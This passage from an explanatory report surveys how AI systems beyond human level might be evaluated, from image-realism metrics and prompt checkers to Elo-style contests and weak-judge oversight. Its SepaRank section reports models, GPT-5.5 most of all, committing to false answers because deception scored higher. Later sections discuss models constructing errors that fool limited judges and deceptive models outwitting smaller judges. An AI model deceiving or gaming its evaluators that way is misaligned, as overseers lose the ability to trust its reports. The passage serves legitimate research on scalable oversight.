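Results are better for some smaller languages. The substitute references that Kanojia and colleagues made for Armenian scored 81 out of 100, the highest of their 16 language pairs, although scores from different groups of annotators aren't strictly comparable. The test had no human translation into Armenian, so the results don't show whether a person would have done better. Human comparisons are often missing for the languages where they would be most informative, because finding qualified translators and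 judges is difficult and expensive.

### What better-than-human translation could mean

In the simplest sense, a system translates better than humans if it makes fewer errors than a stated group of translators working under stated conditions. Experts can measure this with MQM as long as they can still find the mistakes that both the system and the translators make. In the 2024 results, systems were already ahead of particular human references in some language pairs. Beating a translator who works with an editor and a subject specialist would be a much stronger result.

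A translation could also be better because it works better for its readers. Suppose two groups of patients read different translations of a medicine leaflet and then answer questions about the dose and side effects. If one group makes fewer mistakes, that is evidence that its translation is better, even if no reviewer could have said so in advance. Readers might even do better with the translation than native speakers do with a badly written original. Whether that is still good translation depends on the purpose, because a clearer leaflet helps patients, but a lawyer may need the translation of a contract to keep a clause as vague as it was in the original.

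One example in the Last Translation Benchmark is the Latin prophecy "Ibis redibis nunquam in bello morieris", which can mean either that a soldier will return and never die in war or that he will never return and will die there, depending on where the reader pauses. Most of the models translated it into clear German with commas, which removed the ambiguity that is the point of the prophecy.

Error counts and comprehension tests measure little of what readers value in a novel or a poem. One translator may keep the rhyme and lose an image, and another may do the reverse. An AI system might find a solution that readers like better than either. Asking readers would show which version they enjoy more but reveal little about how faithful it is, because most people who read a translation can't read the original.

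## Image generation: when the judge's eye is the limit

Unlike most readers of a translation, anyone who asks an AI system for a picture can compare the result with the prompt, the text that describes the picture they want. But matching the prompt is only part of what makes a picture good. If the prompt asks for a photograph of three red bicycles outside a bakery, the picture may show three red bicycles that look like plastic, or it may look like a real photograph but show four. It may also get all of this right and still be dull. Researchers therefore test image generators for realism (whether a picture could pass for a photograph), obedience (whether it shows what the prompt asked for) and appeal (whether people like it).

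"Above human level" means something different for realism, prompt-following and appeal. A system can make more realistic pictures than any human painter, but they can't look more like photographs than real photographs do. A picture that meets every condition in its prompt can't follow the prompt any better, though a system may be able to follow prompts that an illustrator couldn't. Appeal has no such limit, because people could like one system's pictures more than any artist's and another system's even more.

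### Realism ends at the photograph

For nearly a decade, the standard measure of realism has been the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. Researchers run a large set of photographs and a large set of generated pictures through Inception-v3, a neural network that recognises objects, and record 2,048 numbers, called features, for each picture. They then compare the two sets:

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_rΣ_g)^½)

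Here μ_r and μ_g are the average features of the real and the generated pictures. Σ_r and Σ_g are tables of how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together, and Tr is the sum of the entries on a table's diagonal. A lower score is better, and zero means these statistics match exactly.

With only one feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose the feature measures how furry an animal looks. If the photographs average 5 with a standard deviation of 2, and the generated pictures average 6 with a standard deviation of 1, the FID is (5 − 6)² + (2 − 1)² = 2.

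A score of zero doesn't guarantee realistic pictures. Half the photographs might show lizards with a furriness of 3 and half cats with a furriness of 7, which gives an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. A generator whose animals follow a bell curve with the same average and standard deviation would score zero, although about two thirds of its animals would be furrier than the lizards and less furry than the cats.

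Real photographs also have an FID above zero. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) compared the training photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, with 50,000 others from it and got an FID of 1.68. They then trained generators to reduce FID directly, and the best reached 0.72. Taken literally, these scores mean that the generator's pictures resemble the training photographs more closely than other real photographs do.

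In a blind vote, Yang and colleagues showed people two grids of nine pictures of the same subject and asked which looked better. They collected 2,929 votes from 17 people across several comparisons. People still preferred real photographs to pictures from the strongest generator in the vote, which had an FID of 0.77. In a separate stress test, the researchers pushed a generator to an extreme Inception Score, an older measure based on the same network as FID. The generator scored 660, against 232 for real photographs, but its pictures had unnatural colours and obvious flaws.

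To make the measure harder to game, Yang and colleagues repeat the FID calculation with six different networks, divide each result by the score of real photographs, and average the six ratios. Real photographs score 1 by definition. Three generators with an FID of 0.72 score between 4.9 and 10.2, while the winner of the vote scores 1.9. The new measure matches the vote better, but it has the same kind of limit because developers could train a generator on all six networks. A ratio below 1 would then mean an unusually close match to the chosen statistics, not superhuman realism.

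### Faces that look more real than real ones

Human viewers can also judge generated pictures to be real more often than real ones. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT create a fictional person to match each of 96 photographs, with a similar background, lighting, gender and ethnicity. They adjusted the colour, contrast and blur of the generated pictures to resemble the photographs, then asked 110 people whether each face was a real photo or computer-generated. The researchers estimated that people judged 80% of the generated faces to be real, compared with 62% of the real faces.

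The viewers were right only 43% of the time, which is clearly worse than chance. Reversing every answer would have made them right 57% of the time, so they could see some difference between ChatGPT's faces and photographs of actual people but misread what it meant. It is more sensible to conclude that they had a mistaken idea of what photographs look like than that their votes measured realism, which would make ChatGPT's faces more real than the photographs.

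*Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* describes one explanation, which is that generated faces mislead people by seeming more average, more familiar and less memorable than real ones. A developer who trained a generator to win votes on which faces look real might therefore produce increasingly average faces that look less like real photographs.

People in other studies have done better. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) showed 172 people 40 faces for 2.75 seconds each. The participants were right 65.5% of the time, and judged about 74% of the real faces and 43% of the generated ones to be real. The type of generator can't fully explain the better results. Ivory and colleagues point out that earlier reports of generated faces being more convincing than real ones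 came from an older kind of generator, but Kramer and colleagues describe theirs as the newer kind. Preparation may matter more, since Ivory's participants studied labelled examples and practised with feedback before they began. They also found the generated faces slightly more distinctive than the real ones, which fits the explanation about average faces.

Training helped in an earlier study too. Nightingale and Farid (2022), in *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, found that 315 untrained people were right 48.2% of the time, while a second group, who had first learned about typical flaws, reached 59%. The subject of the picture may also matter. *What you see is not what you get anymore* cites a study in which 50,444 people judged portraits, full-length shots and group scenes, and recognised 76% of the generated pictures and 74% of the authentic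 ones.

Viewers also recognise generated images better when they have genuine photographs for comparison. In a study of celebrities' faces by Kramer and colleagues, people recognised only 32% of the generated pictures as generated, and knowing a celebrity's face well didn't help. A different group, shown two genuine photographs of the same person beside each picture, recognised 56%. Expertise may help less than expected. In *Interpretation of AI-Generated vs. Human-Made Images*, visual professionals rated both AI-generated and human-made images as more realistic than other people did, but the gap between the two kinds of image was about the same for both groups.

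A "realism score" from human viewers therefore depends on who they are, how they prepared and what they can compare the picture with. It also reaches a limit once even well-prepared viewers do no better than chance, because they can't then show that the next generator is more realistic. Software that detects generated images might still find differences, but no generator can do better than making images that are indistinguishable from real ones.

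### When the checker falls behind the pictures

Checking whether a picture matches its prompt seems easier to automate, because a program can look for what the prompt asked for. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) has 553 simple prompts about objects and their colours, positions and number, up to four. One neural network finds the objects in the generated picture and draws a box around each. A second network identifies their colours, and a formula compares the boxes to determine whether one object is to the left of or above another.

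The method worked well on the generators of its time and agreed with people on 83% of pictures. Two years later, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, had three people check each picture from eight generators. They found that the automatic scores had drifted away from human judgement. Four of the eight show the pattern:

| Generator | GenEval's automatic score | Score from human judges |
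|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% |

The checker ranks Gemini behind Bagel and Qwen-Image, while the human judges rank it first. With more detailed versions of the prompts, Gemini scored 96.7% with the human judges, which leaves almost no room for improvement. Its automatic score of 82.1% alone would have made the test look far from saturated.

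The object-finding network was trained on ordinary photographs, in which a dining table usually appears from above with chairs or people around it. Newer generators draw tables in other ways, and the network fails to detect them. The position formula can fail on a suitcase under a table because their bounding boxes overlap too much. *Echo-4o* (2025) reports that the checker often marks a correct picture of a green hotdog as wrong, since hotdogs are rarely green.

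Wrong rejections account for most of Gemini's recorded failures. The checker rejected about 25% of Gemini's pictures, while the human judges rejected 7%. *EPIC* (2026), which describes a way to make generators follow prompts more closely, reports a GenEval score of 90% but treats the test as secondary because of its saturation and drift. GPT-5.5 re-examined pictures that the checker had rejected and marked some as correct, including ones that tested counting and position.

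Kamath and colleagues built a harder test, GenEval 2, with 800 prompts that combine three to ten elements, such as "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants". Human judges found that Qwen-Image got 85.3% of the elements right but only 35.8% of whole prompts. Errors add up across a prompt, so a generator with an independent 85.3% chance of getting each element right would get about 38% of these prompts entirely right. It would also get about 20% of the ten-element prompts right, but the leading generators averaged close to zero on those, so each element seems to be harder to get right in a long prompt.

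GenEval 2 scores pictures automatically by asking a general-purpose vision model one question about each element. When Kamath and colleagues instead asked vision models a single question about the whole picture, the models' agreement with people declined on pictures from generators newer than the models. Asking about each element separately reduced the decline, but the researchers expect that it could return over a longer period.

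### Twenty-three dice that add up to 131

Test-makers can still raise the difficulty by asking for exact content. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) includes prompts for a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun, twelve printed lines that all end in "-ation", and the structural diagram of a given molecule. Another prompt is for 23 dice that add up to 131, so at least 16 of them must show a six.

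Even strong vision models count poorly in a single pass, so the checker works in steps. Gemini 2.5 Flash draws a box around each die, checks that the boxes fit and tries again if they don't. A short program then counts the boxes and adds up the numbers. On 117 questions of this kind, drawing boxes or guide lines raised agreement with human judges from 68.4% to 91.5%.

Scores on the 801 prompts are low partly by design, as on Humanity's Last Exam. The best dedicated image generator, Nano Banana Pro, met all the hard conditions on 23.9% of the tasks that the checker could score, while GPT-6 Astra, which writes a program that draws the picture, reached 40.5%. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in planning a picture rather than drawing it. Having GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the prompts for GPT-Image-2.5 raised the generator's score from 14.9% to 33.0%. The score rose from 6.5% to 55.8% on prompts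 that require a calculation, such as the dice, but fell from 18.4% to 12.5% on spatial prompts.

A person can set tasks like these without being able to draw, and can make them harder by changing a number. In principle, they could request a wiring diagram with 10,000 connections and have a program check every connection against a list. Few illustrators would finish such a diagram without a mistake, so the test could measure obedience well above human level.

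The checker has to be able to read the picture. A checker that misreads one die in a thousand will make at least one mistake on about 2% of pictures with 23 dice, but on about 90% of pictures with 2,300 dice. Hu and colleagues drop a task when the checker can't locate the objects reliably, which happens most often with weaker generators. This may inflate those generators' scores, because some of their worst pictures go ungraded.

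### Votes for the picture people prefer

Researchers usually measure appeal with blind votes. A website such as the Artificial Analysis arena shows a visitor two pictures without naming the systems that made them, and the visitor picks one. After many votes, each system gets a rating, and a larger gap between two ratings means the higher-rated system should win more often.

Nobody has to define a perfect picture, so the rating has no maximum. Voters who prefer System A's pictures to those of the best illustrators can still prefer System B's to System A's. The votes can therefore rank two systems that both surpass human artists, but only on differences that voters notice and care about.

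Suppose the shadows in System A's pictures always fall in the right direction, while System B's often don't. If one voter in ten notices and votes for A, and the others choose at random, A wins 55% of the votes. The organisers would need about 400 votes before that lead reached twice its standard error. If only one voter in a hundred notices, A wins 50.5%, and they would need about 40,000. Now suppose one voter in ten votes for A because of the shadows, three in ten vote for B because they prefer its stronger colours, and the rest choose at random. B wins 60% of the votes, and extra votes only make the organisers more confident that B is better.

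Some programs that predict which picture people would prefer seem to give higher scores to stronger colours. Developers use these programs because they are cheaper than hiring a crowd of people to judge. *Guidance Matters* (2026) tested several by changing the colour saturation of 20 ordinary photographs, and most of the programs tended to score the pictures higher when the colours were stronger. Scores from one program, HPS v2, also rose when the researchers turned up the setting that controls how strongly a generator follows its prompt. The programs were trained on human choices, so their scores may reflect a real preference for bright pictures or exaggerate a slight one. Either way, a developer who trains a generator to raise these scores could get brighter pictures that people don't like any better.

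Votes on appeal also reflect the other two qualities, since a voter may reject a picture for having one bicycle too many. Hu and colleagues found that generators that scored higher on their test of following prompts usually had higher ratings in three voting arenas. But Nano Banana Pro, which scored highest of the dedicated generators on that test, ranked only in the middle of all three arenas. Pictures made by programs that GPT-6 Astra wrote followed the prompts even more closely, but an AI judge gave them 4.61 out of 10 for beauty, compared with 5.51 for GPT-Image-2.5's pictures. A single rating would not show that a teacher who needs a correct diagram should choose a different system from a designer who needs an attractive poster.

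People often agree on whether a picture follows its prompt. In the GenEval study, all three judges gave the same answer for 85.1% of the pictures. There is less reason to expect agreement about appeal, because two people can see the same things in a picture and like it to different degrees. Professional illustrators voting in an arena might rank systems differently from casual visitors, and neither ranking would be wrong.

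Translation leaves less room for taste than image generation, since anyone who knows German can point to the error if "halb drei" isn't translated as 2:30. The prompt "a dog on a beach at sunset" leaves the breed, weather, angle and style open, so a picture can disappoint without containing an error. Image prompts that specify exact content are closer to translation because they leave less open.

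For pictures with a practical purpose, an examiner can measure results instead of asking for opinions, as with the translated medicine leaflet. If two systems illustrate the instructions for assembling a chair, the time people take to build it could show which drawings are better, even if most people would prefer the others.

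## Ranking systems against one another without an answer key

The arenas that rate image generators borrow their arithmetic from chess. Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, devised a rating system that the US Chess Federation adopted in 1960. An Elo rating is a relative rating, meaning a score that comes from comparing players or AI systems with one another rather than with a fixed standard. When player A meets player B, the formula predicts A's score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half:

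expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

If A's rating is 200 points higher than its opponent's, A's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or 0.76, so A should collect about 76 points from 100 games. After each game, a top player's rating changes by ten times the difference between their actual and expected scores, so A gains 2.4 rating points for a win and loses 7.6 for a defeat.

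Elo's formula is a special case of the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every player a strength and makes the chance of winning equal to that player's share of the two strengths combined:

P(A beats B) = A's strength / (A's strength + B's strength)

A system with a 200-point Elo lead has about 3.2 times its opponent's strength. The curve is the same as in item response theory, with an opponent in place of the test item. One unit of ability on the scale used for the 200-item test equals about 174 Elo points.

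### Chess beyond the grandmasters

Suppose a chess program scores 76% against the best human, and a newer program scores 76% against the first one. The newer program's rating is then 400 points above the human's, although the two have never met, and the rating formula predicts it would score 91% against the human. A third program can extend the scale by another 200 points. Nobody has to understand the moves, because each step needs only two players of roughly similar strength and the rules of chess to determine who won.

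By 2023 chess programs had ratings above 3,500, while the highest human rating ever is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. The programs mostly play other programs on standard hardware, so the two ratings come from different pools of players and the exact gap means little. The same is true of the score it implies, about 97% for the program against Carlsen at his peak. The ranking of the programs against one another is much more trustworthy because it is based on games they played.

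A single rating can still mislead, because the formula assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will beat C even more often. That assumption fails for some real players, as it does for rock, paper and scissors. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr point out in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) that strong Go programs can lose to simple strategies designed to exploit them. Ratings from ordinary games don't reveal this weakness.

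Even a contest between players can saturate. Above some level of skill, a chess program playing white can force a draw from the usual starting position against any opponent. If two such programs play equal numbers of games with each colour, the weaker one scores at least 25%, so the rating gap measured from their games can't exceed about 191 Elo points. Organisers can make the task harder by starting games from positions in which one side is nearly lost, but somebody has to find those positions.

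The larger obstacle is that most tasks, unlike chess, have no rule that determines the winner. For example, two models can argue indefinitely about a diagnosis or a proof. Each method in the rest of this section uses a substitute for such a rule.

### A duel with thirty problems each

In 1535 Antonio Maria Fior challenged the Venetian mathematician Niccolò Tartaglia to a contest. Each man left thirty problems with a notary for the other to solve, and whoever solved more within fifty days would win. Tartaglia won by solving all thirty, while Fior solved none.

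*MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) runs the same contest among 19 AI models. Each model writes 30 problems, makes them harder in a further round, and supplies each answer as a single mathematical expression. Every other model then attempts the problems, and a program compares their answers with the supplied ones. If at least one solver disagrees with the supplied answer, another model, GPT-5.4, checks whether the problem has a unique solution and picks the correct answer from those given. It rejected 11 of the 570 problems. A Bradley–Terry model then treats each attempt as a match between a solver and a problem.

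This approach is attractive because the test gets harder as the contestants improve. About 28% of the problems written by the two strongest newcomers were too hard for at least one of the three previously best models, compared with 8% of the problems written by everyone else. But models, like people, find it difficult to write hard problems. 39% of the problems were solved by every solver, so they did not affect the ranking.

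GPT-5.4 was both the referee and the highest-rated solver, so if it misinterprets a problem when solving it, it may well repeat the mistake when judging the answers. The contest also needs answers short enough for a program to compare, which rules out most proofs.

### An answer stands until someone finds the mistake

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* proposes a contest that allows proofs and leaves the final decision to people, while asking much less of them than a full review. Its method, Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, relies on error witnesses, such as a counterexample to one step of an argument. A person who could never certify a 50-page proof may still be able to confirm that a claim on page 12 fails when n is 3. The rule against "sestry" in the Last Translation Benchmark worked similarly.

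Marro and colleagues organise the contest in five steps.

1. A model writes a question in an assigned area of mathematics and answers it.
2. Every other model looks for faults in the question and in its author's answer. A single successful objection removes the question, and the author may try again up to a limit of five attempts.
3. The other models answer the questions that remain.
4. The author of the question either accepts each answer or points to a specific error and supplies the evidence. It may also object that the answer leaves out too much for anyone to check.
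5. If there is an objection, the two models can argue for up to five turns each, and the models outside the dispute vote. A unanimous vote stands. Otherwise a person rules on that objection and nothing else.

An answer counts as correct if no objection to it succeeds. The second step stops authors from asking questions they cannot answer themselves. It would not stop the factoring trick, because the author already knows the factors.

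The statistics again follow Bradley and Terry. The chance that an answer survives depends on

answerer's strength − author's strength − extra difficulty of this question

An author's strength covers both writing hard questions and finding mistakes in the responses. Marro and colleagues considered rating the two skills separately, but when an answer is not shown to be wrong, the recorded result is the same whether the question was easy or the author missed an error.

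In the trial, eight models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 each wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, 352 in total. Of these, 271 passed the second step. GPT-3.5 wrote a valid question in only eight areas, while the four strongest models did so in all 44. Seven models attempted each question that passed, so the ranking is based on 1,897 results.

The human work took about 90 hours and produced 186 rulings, or about half an hour per ruling. Of these rulings, 125 came from preliminary experiments and earlier attempts at questions. The judges had master's degrees or doctorates in mathematics or computer science and could use any tool, including language models. Their work cost far less than paying research mathematicians to write a new benchmark.

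People also oversaw less of the process than the design suggests. In the main run, they ruled on 44 disputed answers and 17 objections to questions or to the question authors' own answers. Question authors accepted 1,201 answers without dispute, and nobody else checked those for mistakes. The models' votes settled nearly all the rest.

The ratings for answering questions had rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 with the models' scores on three mathematics contests. High correlations were easy to get because the models differed so much in ability. On the AIME contest, the four strongest models scored between 89% and 96% and the other four between 6% and 20%. A method that separated these two groups but ordered the models randomly within each would get a correlation of about 0.76 on average. The trial is therefore good evidence that the ratings can detect large differences in ability, but much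 weaker evidence that they can detect the small differences between leading models, which existing tests struggle to measure.

The ratings did better on a second check, in which the researchers fitted them on four fifths of the questions and used them to predict who would win on the remaining fifth. The predictions were right 92% of the time, compared with 65% for always guessing the more common outcome. The ratings therefore measure something stable, though the trial doesn't show how finely they measure it.

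Marro and colleagues also looked for undetected mistakes by having GPT-5.4 compare pairs of surviving answers to the same question. It judged 160 of 3,779 pairs incompatible, so at least one answer in each of those pairs must have been wrong. The rate was between 14% and 19% for pairs that included GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs of leading models. The researchers take this as a sign that fewer errors go undetected as models improve. That may be true, but two strong models that make the same mistake also produce compatible answers.

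### Can people judge an argument they could not have made?

Nobody has superhuman proofs to test human judges on, so Marro and colleagues tested weak models as judges instead. They replaced the human rulings with those of each of the eight models in turn, then recalculated the ratings. Even with GPT-3.5 as the judge, the order of the answerers hardly changed, and the rank correlations with the original order ranged from 0.98 to 1.

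Much of that agreement follows from the design. People had made only 61 rulings in the main run, so most of the 1,897 results would have been the same whoever replaced those people. A more direct comparison treats GPT-5.4's judgments as correct. By that standard, GPT-3.5 answered only 16% of the questions correctly but judged 95% of critiques correctly, and the other models judged 88% to 96% correctly.

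Those percentages also need a baseline. When the models voted unanimously on disputed answers, they upheld 566 objections and rejected 10, so a judge who accepted every objection would have agreed with almost all of those verdicts. The experiment shows that weak judges can recognise a real mistake when a stronger model points to it. It contains too few false objections to show whether they can recognise those as well, and a judge who cannot will take marks away from the better system.

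In one dispute the judges had to settle, the answering model had written about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces and called one measure of their size by the name of another. Its critic pointed out the mistake, and the answering model admitted it during the debate. The other judges upheld the objection, but GPT-3.5 voted for the answering model even though it wrote that the critique was valid.

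Judging is easy when an opponent admits its mistakes, but a system might instead try to win by defending a false step with an argument that the judge cannot fault, or by attacking a sound step. Marro and colleagues acknowledge that models could learn to construct errors that escape limited judges. They cite a proof by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras that, for a broad class of problems, a judge with little computing power can settle disputes between far stronger debaters. However, the proof assumes a formal judge who follows the procedure without error, and a tired mathematician with only half an hour may make mistakes.

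The subject matter also favoured the weak judges. One question asked for the singular points of the curve y³ = x⁵ − x⁴, and others asked for standard facts about well-known spaces. GPT-3.5 could rarely give complete answers, but it had probably learned all the concepts from textbooks. A superhuman proof, however, might depend on ideas that no person has learned. Even checking the definitions behind OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof took five physicists much longer than half an hour.

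Generalizing from weak models to people as judges is fairly safe when an objection rests on a calculation or a counterexample, because the judge can check it without trusting either side. It is much less safe when the objection is that a definition fails to capture what it should, or that a gap in the argument matters.

Under the rule about obscure answers, the answerer loses if a judge agrees that an answer leaves out too much to be checked in the time available, even if the answer is right. A stronger system that explains its answers badly could therefore rank below a weaker one that writes clearly. That penalty is reasonable for many users, but it means the rating measures a system's ability to give answers that people can check, which may be lower than its ability to find right answers.

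### Rewarding questions that split the field

Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale* that the difficulty of testing systems above human level is inherent in absolute scales, and they propose a contest without a judge, called SepaRank. One model proposes a yes-or-no question and privately commits to an answer. The other models, called solvers, each report the probability that the proposer committed to "yes".

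The proposer's reward is the variance of the solvers' reports, so it is higher when the reports are further apart. If five solvers report 90%, 90%, 50%, 10% and 10%, the reward is 0.128. If all five report 50%, it is zero. The solvers are scored against the answer the proposer committed to, using the same Brier score as ForecastBench. If that answer is "yes", the first two solvers get a penalty of 0.01 each, the third 0.25, and the last two 0.81 each.

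Han and colleagues deal with questions that depend on a secret by rewarding the proposer only if some solvers know, or think they know, something that the others don't. If the question is whether the proposer is thinking of an even number, every sensible solver says 50%, and the proposer gets nothing.

Proposers can also magnify a small difference in ability by bundling several statements into one question. If one solver is 99% sure of each of 20 statements and another is 95% sure, they will give probabilities of about 82% and 36% that all 20 are true (assuming mistakes are independent). Han and colleagues accept this as a legitimate way to make a question harder, since getting all the parts right can take more knowledge or more careful reasoning.

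The contest included 11 models from five companies, with five solvers per question. In one version the proposers wrote short programs that output yes or no, and in the other they asked questions in ordinary English. Each model ran at its lowest reasoning setting to save money. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 took the top two places in both versions, and GPT-4o mini came last. With English questions, many neighbouring models in the ranking were too close to separate.

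SepaRank's scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the models' average on a set of established benchmarks. Correlations with individual benchmarks ranged from 0.95 for WinoGrande to 0.61 for a variant of GSM8K, with 0.91 for GPQA Diamond and 0.70 for AIME. As with Marro's eight models, high correlations were easier to get because the models differed widely in ability, from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.5. Even so, SepaRank came strikingly close to the usual order without an answer key, a judge or human-written questions.

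The trouble is that the scoring rewarded deception. In the version with programs, an observer could run each program to check whether its author had committed to the true output. The models committed to the true output 87% of the time, but false commitments scored 2.4 times as much, perhaps because they separated solvers who worked out the output from solvers who expected a trick. GPT-5.5, the best scorer, was also the least honest, and alternated true and false commitments on the same kind of program. Claude Opus 4.8 committed honestly 97.5% of the time, added helpful comments to most of its programs, and placed lower than its other results would suggest.

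Solvers had to adapt because they are scored against the answer the asker committed to, even if it is false. One player asked whether 2 + 2 equals 4 and committed to "no". Qwen 3.7-Max then treated this player as unpredictable and answered 50% from then on. Another player kept asking whether the current year was 2025 or 2026 and always committed to "yes", so Kimi K2.7 predicted "yes" whichever year the question named. Han and colleagues regard predicting an opponent's behavior as part of intelligence, but it is a different skill from knowing what year it is, and someone choosing a model for medical advice would want the two measured separately.

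For programs, the organisers could remove the incentive to lie by replacing the commitment with the program's actual output, but that would turn SepaRank back into a contest on tasks that a computer can check. Nobody can make this correction for open-ended questions, where the contest does without a judge.

The contest also may not separate the strongest models from one another. A proposer can earn a good reward by asking something that the strong models know and the weak ones don't, which doesn't help rank the strong models. Han and colleagues suggest choosing successful models as solvers more often as the games go on, so that proposers have to find questions that only some of the leading models can answer.

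### Peers, specialists and contradictions

Other methods use weaker evidence than an upheld objection. Peer prediction, which economists developed to get honest reports out of people when nobody can check them, scores an answer by how well it helps to predict other people's answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. A small model estimates the probability of model B's answer, then reads model A's answer and estimates again. Model A earns

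log(probability after reading A's answer) − log(probability before)

If the probability rises from 20% to 60%, A earns log 3, or about 1.1. The idea is that someone who understands a tricky problem can often see where others will go wrong, so an informed answer helps predict everyone else's.

Qiu and colleagues compared peer prediction with asking the small model to judge the answers, after telling some of the participants to deceive. Judging did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, while peer prediction still worked when they were more than 100 times larger. That is a serious warning for any contest in which weak judges assess strong models' arguments, although Marro's judges at least had an opponent to point out the errors. The experiments used models from 2024 and tested only deception that the models had been told to carry out. The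 theory behind peer prediction also assumes that participants don't collude, and Qiu and colleagues say the problem of collusion needs more research.

A different approach keeps people in the system and asks them only what they are sure of. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, a randomly chosen specialist looks at one of the options on a multiple-choice question and says whether it is right. When the specialist rules the option out, the researchers record whether the system had chosen it. With K options, and q as the share of these questions on which the system avoided the rejected option, the estimate is

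accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

A system that avoids the rejected option 90% of the time on four-option questions has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. A wrong answer has a one-in-three chance of being the option the specialist rejected, so a system that is wrong 30% of the time picks the rejected option 10% of the time.

On a set of medical exam questions, 300 such rejections gave an average estimate of 92.7% over three runs, the same as the full answer key. But the researchers generated the rejections from the known answers, so they contained none of the mistakes a specialist might make. The method also needs many labels. For a system with 70% accuracy on four-option questions, it takes almost four times as many rejections as ordinary answers to get the same precision. With 16 options and 20% accuracy, it takes about 71 times as many.

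Consistency checks need no labels. If a forecaster gives a team a 50% chance of winning a tournament, it must give the team at least a 50% chance of getting through the first round. A lower figure is a mistake, and people can spot it without knowing anything about the teams. Fluri and colleagues ran consistency checks on Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any person. In a position without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing about the game, yet in some positions doing so changed the program's estimate of its winning chances by up to 69%. Such large errors were rare. In about 180 of 200,000 random positions of this kind, the program's evaluations differed by more than 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1.

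A beginner can therefore prove that a superhuman program has made a serious error, but not which of the two evaluations is wrong. Passing the test proves little, because a program could give the same wrong estimate for both boards. These checks are better for finding faults in a system than for ranking systems, although counting contradictions does give a minimum for the number of errors.

### Order without a level

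Elo predictions depend only on the gaps between ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating in a pool changes none of them. Elo ratings can therefore show that one model is likely to beat another, but not whether either is any good. Of the methods above, only the specialists' rejections give an estimate of accuracy itself.

The same problem arises when comparing chess players from different generations. Around 1979 only one active player had a rating above 2,700, and by September 2012 there were 44. Either the players had improved or the ratings had drifted upwards, and it is impossible to tell which from the ratings alone. Regan and Haworth used a strong chess engine to evaluate the moves from rated tournaments, and found little or no drift between 1976 and 2009. They could do this because the engine was a much better judge of moves than the players were. Nobody has such a judge for the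 best AI system of the day, although a later system might be able to serve as one. Marro and colleagues similarly note that anyone can rerun their contest on the old questions with stronger critics.

Test-makers can also measure progress by keeping an old model in the pool as a fixed point, as Xu and colleagues do by setting Grok 4.1 Fast's rating at 1,500. Once newer models almost never lose where the old one wins, the comparison falls on the flat part of the curve, where win rates barely change as ratings rise. The scale then has to run through a chain of models in between, and each link adds some error.

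The size of a gap also depends on the tasks used to measure it. *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark for finding the causes of data faults, includes a contest in which models set tasks for one another. The ratings clearly separated the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the two worst from the rest, but those in the middle overlapped. The paper presents the contest as a protocol, not yet as a definitive measure. On artificial faults, GPT-5.6 Sol named the right cause first 69% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Flash 41%. On natural faults, the figures were 97% and 5%. The order stayed the same, but the gap grew from 28 to 92 percentage points, so a buyer who relied on the results for artificial faults would have greatly underestimated the gap on natural ones.

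A ranking may hardly matter for a safety decision. A developer who needs to show that a model can't help someone make a weapon learns nothing useful from knowing that it ranks third of 11, because all 11 models might be able to help, or none of them might.

Mistakes that every system makes are even harder to deal with. In *MathDuels*, GPT-5.4 examines a problem only if some solver disagrees with its author. If all 19 models rely on the same false theorem, they all give the same wrong answer and get credit for it. In Marro's contest, no system objects to the shared mistake. Peer prediction can even reward it, because an answer that repeats a common misconception predicts the other systems' answers very well. Shared mistakes are a realistic worry because leading models learn from much of the same text, and some have learned from one another's output. A specialist, an experiment or a later event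 can expose such a mistake because each comes from outside the group.

The evidence for these methods also comes from tests below the level of ability they are meant to measure. Marro and colleagues checked their ratings against contests that people had written and marked, and Han and colleagues used established benchmarks. Qiu and colleagues tested peer prediction on questions with known answers. Agreement with a human test is reassuring, but there is little need for a substitute where that test works. If a new ranking starts to disagree with the old tests once systems pass human level, it may reflect an improvement the tests can't measure, or the method may have stopped working.

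Chess could be used to test this, because its best programs are far above human level and games between them provide a trustworthy ranking. Researchers could have programs of different strengths recommend moves and criticise one another's recommendations, while ordinary club players rule on the objections without seeing any results. They could then compare the ranking from those rulings with the one from the games. If the rulings put the strongest programs in the right order, that would be much better evidence than anything GPT-3.5 can provide. If they didn't, researchers could learn from the transcripts which kinds of objection had fooled the club players.
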